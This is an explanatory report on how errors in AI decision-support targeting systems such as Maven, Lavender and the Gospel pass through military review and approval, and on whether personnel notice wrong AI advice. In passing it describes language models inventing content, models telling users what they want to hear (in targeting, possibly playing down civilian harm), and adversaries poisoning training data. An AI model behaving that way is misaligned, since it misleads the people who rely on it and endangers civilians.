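# Military Errors Caused by AI-Supplied Information: Who Notices Them and Who Is Blamed

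## Who decides what when AI supplies the information

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to find, combine, summarise or rank information, or to recommend actions, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort satellite images and intercepted calls, draft briefings and propose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days during the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces chose many of those targets with the help of one decision-support system, the Maven Smart System. People still approve strikes, but much of what they know about a target now reaches them through software, and some of it will be wrong.

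*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer support for military decisions to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand. Today's systems learn patterns from data instead. The paper distinguishes intelligence processing from target nomination. In intelligence processing, software turns raw material into something an analyst can read, for instance by translating and summarising radio traffic. In target nomination, it helps produce a proposal to attack a person, place or object, which others must still check and approve. Israel's Lavender system, which outsiders know mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, scores individuals on phone metadata, social media links and changes of address, then ranks them for possible attack. Both kinds of system can make the same mistake, as Wood and colleagues note, but fewer steps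 separate a mistake in target nomination from someone's death.

### The difference from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time. Some anti-radar missiles have worked this way for decades. A decision-support system only gives a person information or a recommendation, which the person can reject.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on the false presumption that software leaves human judgement intact if it only shapes a decision. They argue that the system has already narrowed the options by the time the human sees them.

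The same product can also fall well within decision support or close to its limit, depending on how its users configure it. Palantir, the American company that builds Maven, told the defence publisher Janes about a set-up in which a person approves a target and the software then connects the sensor to the weapon. In one example, which Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. A Palantir executive said that the military decides how far to automate, within the law.

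### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have computers sort drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it until 2018, when the company withdrew after employee protests, and Palantir stepped in. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of the project. The think tank CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pieced together how it works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

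The platform first puts many kinds of data on one map, including drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a human analyst validates the label. A user who selects a detection sees which aircraft or missiles could reach it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

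The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers targets, staff and time, and includes no error rate. A cell of 20 also has far fewer people who could notice a mistake than a staff of 2,000.

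Maven's use has spread beyond specialists. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later than the computer-vision models that label objects in pictures, and they produce text. They answer analysts' typed questions about the battlefield, digest uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and generate a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports. Anyone who looks at an image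 can see a yellow box around the wrong truck, but errors in text are harder to notice because a reader may not be able to tell from a fluent paragraph which of its sources was wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state falsehoods confidently and invent justifications for them.

Until 2026 the language model inside Maven was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic then came into dispute over the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anyone now investigating a strike from the first days of the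 Iran war will therefore find a different model in Maven from the one used at the time.

Language models also reach officers through routine staff work. One official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, told Vincent that staff were under a standing order to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. A summary given to a commander may therefore rely on a model as much as a target list does, and there may be no sign of this on the page.

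### The people between the data and the strike

A strike passes through several people on or beside the chain of command, the line of authority from the most senior commander to the person who carries out an order. In an invented but realistic case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask an AI system for targets and receive a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. Then the target prepares to move, and the only weapon close enough has a larger blast. The commander and a lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

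The *intelligence analyst* has to identify the object by opening the labelled image, comparing it with other sources and checking how old each one is.

The *targeting officer* plans the attack on an identified object by determining its exact coordinates, choosing a suitable weapon and estimating the damage around it. The US Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) also requires targeting staff at flying units to evaluate work from other headquarters, including its location data, and to send any change to the weapon plan to the engagement authority for validation before the mission.

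The *lawyer*, a judge advocate in US forces, advises on whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. The lawyer relies on the facts in the file, so if the file wrongly describes a building as a barracks, the legal advice will be about attacking a barracks.

The *approving officer* is the commander or delegate with authority to approve a particular strike. Under the US Air Force's targeting doctrine, *AFDP 3-60 Targeting*, staff review likely civilian harm, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list of protected places before they obtain that approval. For urgent targets, the authority can pass from the overall commander to the air commander and then to the head of an operations centre, though some sensitive targets need approval from higher up. *AFDP 3-60* favours delegating to whoever has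 the best information, but acknowledges that faster decisions raise risk because they leave less time for detailed coordination.

The *weapon crew* must understand the order it receives and carry it out. Sometimes a commander gives the crew authority to fire once certain criteria are met, and the crew then has a decision of its own to make. A crew that launches a missile at a target hundreds of kilometres away can verify little beyond the coordinates and the order.

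Only some of these checks re-examine what the object is. A lawyer, a weapons specialist and a crew can all do their work carefully even though the object has been misidentified.

Other people shape the strike without taking part in the operation. The *database owner* keeps the standing record of facilities from which planners draw targets, and must keep its entries correct and current. According to Air Force doctrine, units that assign their own target identifiers can cause confusion that leads to targeting errors. The *software supplier* must test the product and disclose its limits. Palantir says, in a news report on LexisNexis, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The *officials who chose the system* must ask whether it suits the task, whether it was adequately tested and whether users have been properly trained.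 Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a March 2026 memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately budgeted programme. Responsibility for the system has moved around inside the Pentagon. From 2022 one office paid for the licences and ran the text functions while a separate agency produced the computer-vision models, so complaints about bad labels and complaints about bad summaries went to different organisations.

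### Cause, answerability and punishment

Suppose a database lists a site as a fuel depot, but it became a bus garage eight years ago. The software ranks the site highly as a target, an analyst accepts the label, a colonel approves the strike, and a crew destroys the garage with mechanics inside. Asking who was responsible combines three separate questions.

One question is who caused the deaths. The analyst, the colonel, the crew, the clerk who never updated the entry and the engineers whose ranking ignored the record's age all helped to cause them. Helping to cause a death does not usually make a person guilty of it.

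Answerability is the duty to account for a decision, including what the decider knew, what they checked and why they went ahead. The duty comes with the post, so the colonel owes that account even after following every procedure, while the clerk may never owe one because nobody outside the database office knows the clerk's name. The Pentagon defends this arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, replied that the company's limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Taken together, the Pentagon's and Palantir's statements mean that suppliers influence what officers see, but only officers answer for what they do with it.

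A person who must answer for an error can be punished only if someone with the power to punish finds that they personally broke a rule or fell below a required standard. The legal standard varies by offence. The colonel might explain everything and rightly face no penalty, while an analyst might lose a job for skipping a checklist item, even though it made no difference to the outcome.

Blame in ordinary speech is looser than any of these. It is a judgement that somebody was at fault, and colleagues, newspapers and bereaved families make it without waiting for an inquiry. A survey that asks people whom they blame measures that judgement, but does not show who would have to explain the strike to a superior or who would go to prison.

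### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst who knows that the software often mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers still forwards every "launcher" without opening the image. The reverse, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, a commander who once saw the software misjudge a convoy goes back to staff estimates that have been wrong more often than the software.

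An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a supposed headquarters although live video shows families at the door. An error of omission is failing to act or to notice something because the system gave no alert. For example, a watch officer might miss a rocket battery crossing the screen because the system didn't draw a box around it.

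One bad outcome does not prove automation bias. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and an analyst working alone is right in 90. An analyst who accepts every output will make five errors of commission, while one who ignores the system will make ten errors. Reliance becomes bias when the analyst had a sign that the system was wrong in a particular case and did not act on it. Human oversight therefore requires more than signing off on what a system proposes; the person must have both the duty and the practical ability to check, correct or stop it.

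### The two-part worry

Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, worries about both "passing the buck", which means shifting accountability onto the AI system, and "accept-and-forget", which means taking its output as correct without checking it. He argues that commanders have a career incentive to pass the buck. A commander who trusts their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say they used the most advanced tool available.

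This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, not a record of what officers have done. Hay admits that nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under the stress of combat. The worry is better treated as two claims, either of which could be false. The first is that when AI-supplied information leads to a wrongful strike, the officers who relied on it will blame someone or something else, such as the software, its maker or a subordinate, and will get away with it. Evidence of officers accepting fault, or of superiors rejecting the excuse, would count against this claim. The second is that many such mistakes will never be recognised by anyone in a position to act. This is harder to test because nobody can count undetected errors. Testing it requires experiments in which the researchers know the right answer in advance, or later investigations thorough enough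 to find what the first reports missed.

An error that no one notices produces no inquiry, so no one has to explain it, and a person who expects no blame has less reason to look for errors. In an invented example, a target file has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong strike has a 50% chance of being discovered, and the approving officer then has a 50% chance of being blamed. An officer who skips the check therefore runs a 0.5% risk of blame. If the chance of discovery drops to 5%, that risk falls to 0.05%, while the check always takes time. Officers have other reasons to check, including not wanting to kill the wrong people or waste a missile. Harsher blame does not always lead to more errors being found, because someone who expects to be ruined for admitting a mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet.

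## How wrong information reaches the officer who approves a strike

### From collection to approval

In the earlier invented example, a database still lists a bus garage as a fuel depot. The site would pass through seven stages before a strike: collection, database entry, fusion or summary by software, target nomination, vetting, legal review and approval by a colonel. An error can enter at any stage, and the next person usually receives a conclusion without the material behind it. Much of the public evidence on how this works in war concerns Gaza. Israeli officers have described their targeting work there to journalists, mostly anonymously.

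Eight years ago a satellite photographed the site with storage tanks in the yard, and an analyst correctly called it a fuel depot. Collection was sound in this case, but it goes wrong most easily when it uses one thing as a proxy for another, such as a phone for its owner. People in a war share and swap phones, and their batteries run out. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that neither cell-tower data nor GPS data alone is accurate enough to locate a phone for a precision attack. The analyst who later receives the location sees only a dot on a map, with no sign of these uncertainties.

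Another risk comes from intercepted speech, which software often transcribes and translates before anyone reads it. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions about what could go* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that the Israeli military heavily used commercial transcription and translation tools and OpenAI models, though the records did not show which ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model can produce text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. The Israeli military says that an Arabic speaker should check translations, but one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The original audio was available, but listening to it took an extra step.

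The database recorded the depot as a row with coordinates and a category. Nobody changed the row when the fuel company moved out and the buses moved in. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but facility records went years without review, a lapse that bears on the Minab strike.

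Israeli records had similar problems. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Six officers said that databases of suspected militants sometimes included outdated data. Human Rights Watch examined data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, and found population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. A planner who opens the depot's row can't tell from the words "fuel depot" whether someone checked them last month or in 2018.

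Next, software combines the old row with newer material. A recent satellite picture shows large vehicles and a fuel pump, and in an intercepted call somebody talks about filling up before the morning. A language model condenses all this into "active fuel depot with heavy vehicle traffic and recent military communications". The model added the word "military", though nobody on the call mentioned an army, and left out the date of the original identification. The summary also makes it look as if three sources agree that the site is a fuel depot, but the picture and the call would fit a bus garage equally well.

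Dwoskin (2024), writing for The Washington Post, reported in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War* that Israeli intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it, but the commanders had only the report. A former senior official said, "Everything was treated as the same," and was not sure that the people writing the reports knew the difference either.

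At target nomination, the software ranks the site high on a list, with a confidence score of 92%, and an analyst puts it forward. Misclassification is a particular danger here because a model learns its categories from one set of places and applies them to others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise flooded buildings from overhead pictures of Houston and may do badly on Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. The person vetting the nomination sees the score, which summarises performance across many past cases but can't show whether the model is right about this yard.

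The vetting analyst opens the recent picture, sees large vehicles and a pump, and confirms the depot label. An analyst who looked for evidence against it would have noticed that the storage tanks were gone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list confirmation bias among the ways oversight fails, because people scrutinise an output less when it matches what they expected.

The lawyer then receives a file about a lawful target, a depot that supplies an army, and concentrates on the houses across the road. The estimate of how many people are in those houses may also be wrong. A soldier described to The Washington Post a method his unit used for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided the estimate by the number of people who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the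 software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for decision.

In an invented example, 4,000 people normally live in a district and phone data suggests that 900 remain. That is 22.5%, so the light is green. If another 600 people are there but uncounted, because their phone batteries are dead or they are children without phones, the true figure is 37.5%, but the commander still sees a green light.

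When the file reaches the colonel, it carries a label, a green light and the approval of several colleagues. Several people seem to have confirmed that the site is a fuel depot, but only one of them examined what it is, and that person saw the picture with the label already above it. An approval can also go out of date. Kingsley describes a strike in November 2023 meant to kill a money changer linked to the armed group Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

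### Errors the software makes and errors it passes on

In the depot file, the language model invented the "military" communications, but the AI only passed on the outdated category, which was already in the database. One way to tell these two kinds of mistake apart is to correct the inputs and run the software again. If the mistake disappears, it came from the inputs.

The clearest examples of software errors come from language tools. According to The Washington Post, an internal Israeli audit found that some systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from talk about fruit. Scoring systems can also mislead when every input is true. A man's suspicion score could rise because he changed his phone and address three times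 in a month, but people fleeing bombing do that too.

General-purpose language models add to the difficulty because nobody can test them on everything users will ask. Probasco and colleagues describe early products intended to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to vehicles through one chat window. They expect operators to use such products for tasks that nobody has validated. An officer reading the answer would be unable to tell that the question was outside what the developers had tested.

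Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could deliberately cause errors by feeding a system false sensor data or corrupting the data from which a model learns. They also describe models that tell users what they want to hear, which in a targeting system could mean playing down civilian harm. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, but their memo does not document a strike that resulted from one.

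Woodcock and Dorsey are more concerned about errors that software passes on than about errors it makes. They argue that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because AI can turn old, faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster than people can verify it. They base this argument on press reports and the design of the systems. They don't measure whether errors are more frequent with AI than without it, and staff working from paper files also struck wrong targets.

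If the error rate stays the same, a system that nominates more targets also nominates more wrong ones. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel, a system described below, produced 100 a day. If 5% of the underlying records were out of date (an invented rate), the old method would produce two or three wrong nominations a year, and the Gospel would produce five a day.

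The two kinds of error require different checks. An analyst who listens to the call will discover that nobody mentioned an army. Checking the source will not correct the depot label, because the eight-year-old photograph does show a depot. Someone willing to doubt the label would have to look at the site again to discover that it is now a garage.

### How much a review catches

Suppose that software and analysts nominate 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and that a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong nominations and 10% of the sound ones. These figures are all invented. The review removes 30 wrong targets and 95 sound ones, leaving 20 wrong and 855 sound. The approving officer therefore approves 875 targets, of which 20, or 2.3%, are wrong. Without the review, 5% would have been wrong.

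Of the reviewer's 125 rejections, only 30 were justified. The other 95, about three in four, blocked legitimate targets. In a real operation nobody knows which rejections are correct, so the justified ones look much like the mistakes. A commander under pressure to keep up the pace of attacks will hear far more complaints about lost targets than thanks for prevented mistakes, and may press the reviewer to object less.

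If a second reviewer also misses 40% of wrong targets but works from different evidence, 8 of the remaining 20 will get through. If both reviewers trust the same outdated record, the second will accept the same wrong targets as the first, and all 20 will get through. Most real arrangements probably fall somewhere between. For example, if half of the 20 come from a record that both reviewers trust, those 10 will get through along with 4 of the other 10, for a total of 14.

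| Review | Wrong targets approved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One reviewer | 20 |
| Two reviewers with independent evidence | 8 |
| Two reviewers, half the missed errors from a shared record | 14 |
| Two reviewers who trust the same record | 20 |

More approvals therefore add protection only if the people approving can be wrong for different reasons. Israel's pre-war procedure reflected this. Three people familiar with the target bank, the standing list of vetted targets, told The Washington Post that analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources. How well this rule works depends on what counts as independent. A phone's location and its contact list may appear in a file as two pieces of evidence, but both will be misleading if the phone now belongs to the suspect's brother.

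The speed of targeting limits how many checks are possible. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the Iran campaign, or one every 69 seconds. They also cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 1,000 an hour, ten-minute reviews would require 167 reviewers working at the same time without a break. With one reviewer per target and the invented rates above, 20 wrong targets would pass review every hour.

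### Why accurate software can make reviewers less watchful

The calculation so far has assumed that the reviewer stays equally alert however accurate the software is. Suppose developers improve the software so that only 5 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, instead of 50. A reviewer who handles 20 files a day will then see a wrong one about every ten working days instead of about every day. If the reviewer keeps the same habits, only 3 of roughly 103 rejections will be justified. The reviewer will learn from experience that the software is usually right and that objecting is usually a mistake. Because this lesson is true on average, it is harder to stay alert for the exceptions.

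Experiments support the idea that steady accuracy encourages over-reliance. In a 2016 review of research on automation bias, Lyell and Coiera reported that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with "automation that was constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). People who have occasionally seen a system fail have a reason to keep checking it.

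That review predates the language models now in military use. Kahn and colleagues (2026) add that today's AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures, so variable accuracy does less to remind users that the system can be wrong. They treat over-reliance mainly as a problem of human factors and training, and in their survey experiment West Point cadets showed less of it than comparable civilians.

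More accurate software can still let fewer wrong targets through, even if it makes reviewers less vigilant. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer trusts the improved software so much that the share of wrong targets caught falls from 60% to 20%. Of the 5 wrong nominations, 4 now get through, compared with 20 originally. But if the developers had only halved the errors, from 50 to 25, the same loss of vigilance would let 20 through, as many as before the improvement. An army that measures only its software would report a clear improvement in both cases.

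Time pressure makes careful checking even harder. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that the shortage of time is sometimes unavoidable. A nuclear missile can arrive less than 30 minutes after launch, and verifying an AI warning may use up the time the AI saved. They argue that commanders in Gaza, however, created the shortage themselves by expecting people to keep pace with the AI. They cite an anonymous source from the Israeli targeting division who said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Kingsley likewise reports that, according to five officers, the army encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day.

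Amoroso and colleagues explain the likely effect through general findings in psychology. People under time pressure judge from what is in front of them and neglect what is missing, and their later estimates stay close to the first figure or label they see. Analysts in a targeting cell have the software's list in front of them. They also have a career incentive to follow it, as Hay saw in commanders. This account of what happened in Gaza is plausible, but nobody has measured these effects in the analysts who worked there.

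Witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September 2026 raised concerns about hurried approval and said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most of the public argument over how much checking takes place is about two Israeli systems. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets, and Lavender suggests people. The Israeli army announced on 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza.

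Human Rights Watch has tried to work out how Lavender scores people, partly from a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software data on people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The software finds characteristics that the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match.

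Nobody has confirmed who in the larger group is a civilian, so a high score means that a person resembles a suspect, not that they belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. Lowering that score adds more people to the list, including more civilians. The choice affects every later file, but an analyst reviewing one name has no say in it.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 published the first detailed account of Lavender in use, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised its claims that the system was about 90% accurate and had listed up to 37,000 people. One source told +972 that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They were not required to examine the raw intelligence. An officer whom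 +972 called B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" (quoted in Common Dreams). The sources also acknowledged that suspects passed their phones to relatives, and that Lavender could then lead officers to the wrong person.

If 10% of 37,000 listings were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people with loose links to an armed group or none at all. This figure counts people listed rather than people killed, since a listing did not always lead to a strike, and it leaves out later mistakes, such as bombing a home after the suspect had gone. Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts, and Human Rights Watch notes that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data raise a person's score. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes occasional mistakes as inevitable in any such system, but reports no sign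 of a process for correcting the model while it is in operational use.

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Under the IDF's rules, nobody may identify a person as a target merely because the database includes them, and an analyst must thoroughly examine any suggestion from the Gospel. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the identification, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation if the tool in it was Lavender.

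The Washington Post later reported that vetting a recommendation from either system took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that the first accounts were too uniform. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in calling the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". But the investigation also contains evidence for those reports. A person familiar with the work said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

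The Post also found that the army had weakened its own safeguard at the outset of the war by requiring only one piece of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. With 1,000 people listed, the reported 10% error rate and the invented reviewers who each miss 40% of errors, two independent checks would leave 16 wrongly listed people, one would leave 40, and none would leave 100.

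Kingsley's interviews suggest that practice differed between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing them talk about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) compared the press accounts with the army's and found them partly consistent. Both can be largely true, because the army describes its written rules and the officers describe what some units did in the first weeks of the war. The testimony is strong evidence that checks were sometimes minimal, but it does not show that 20-second checks were the norm. The army's statement describes the stages of review in detail but gives no review times, error rate or count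 of how often superiors overruled analysts.

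## Whether military personnel notice wrong AI advice

The dispute over Lavender can't show how often reviewers catch a wrong nomination, because nobody outside the Israeli army knows which nominations were wrong. Experiments can measure this, because researchers set a task whose answer they know, add advice that is sometimes false, and count how often participants follow it. Few such experiments have involved military personnel, and those that planted false advice used cadets rather than serving officers.

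Much of the writing on military AI assumes that people will defer to it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warns that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. *AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, repeats the report of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa who helped run one of the experiments described below, complains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that scholars often assume human judgement will shrink to a rubber stamp, and have said so often enough that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in a decision to strike.

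### The aircraft task

The best-known test began as a 2022 civilian survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Each participant looked at a picture of a military aircraft and said whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

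Participants first did five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten timed rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers presented this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. In some rounds the team could not be reached, and the first answer stood.

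Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, in which people with a little knowledge believe they understand a technology before they have learned its limits.

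However, the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right after good advice, so the figures on accuracy are more useful here. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those who knew little about AI improved their answers in about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice. For those who knew the most, the share was nearly 70%.

Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public could stand in for soldiers in this task. They saw no reason why soldiers would do it differently, since it is the kind of work that fairly junior personnel would do. The next study tested that assumption.

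### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers counted automation bias when a participant answered correctly, received wrong advice from the AI and switched to the wrong answer. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. The paper also gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2% from a statistical model.

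The two pairs differ mainly in their denominators. The lower pair divides the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rate because about half of the advice was wrong. The paper does not say exactly how many rounds with wrong advice each group had, so the fourth and fifth rows below assume an even split.

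| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Share according to the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher pair of rates better shows who notices wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and the participant could have checked, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and civilians more than one time in six. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, but the uncertainty ranges do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians).

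Even the higher pair leaves out a failure that matters in targeting, when the AI confirms a mistake the person has already made. A participant who misidentified the aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no answer to change, so the researchers did not count an error. If the cadets' first answers in these rounds were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then about 59 of the 258 wrong-advice rounds began with a mistake that the AI confirmed, nearly three times the 20 errors counted. The analyst in the earlier example who already believed that the bus garage was a fuel depot was in the same position.

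### The figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the figures probably don't support this.

The paper defines aversion as rejecting correct advice, and following advice as changing one's answer to match it. It leaves unclear how participants whose first answer was already right were counted. They had no reason to change their answer, so the definitions, read literally, would class them as averse to an AI they agreed with.

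Most of the supposedly averse cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly, seen that the AI agreed and moved on. The researchers counted 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, who received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds. If only cadets who started with a wrong answer could count as averse, they would have had to misidentify the aircraft almost nine times out of ten. In practice they had been right 77% of the time.

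The paper acknowledges that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. The experiment therefore provides useful evidence on how often cadets accept bad advice, but very little on how often they reject good advice.

### Why the cadets did better

One possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the civilians averaged 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help, especially from an adviser with "extensive testing and training". In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores,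 but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues favour another explanation, that training at West Point, including its teaching about AI, leaves cadets with a more realistic level of trust, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. In its favour, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets responded in much the same way to human analysts as to AI, so they may simply be good at weighing advice from any source. In the model, neither background in AI nor attitude to it predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice, although background should have made some difference if lessons about AI were the cause.

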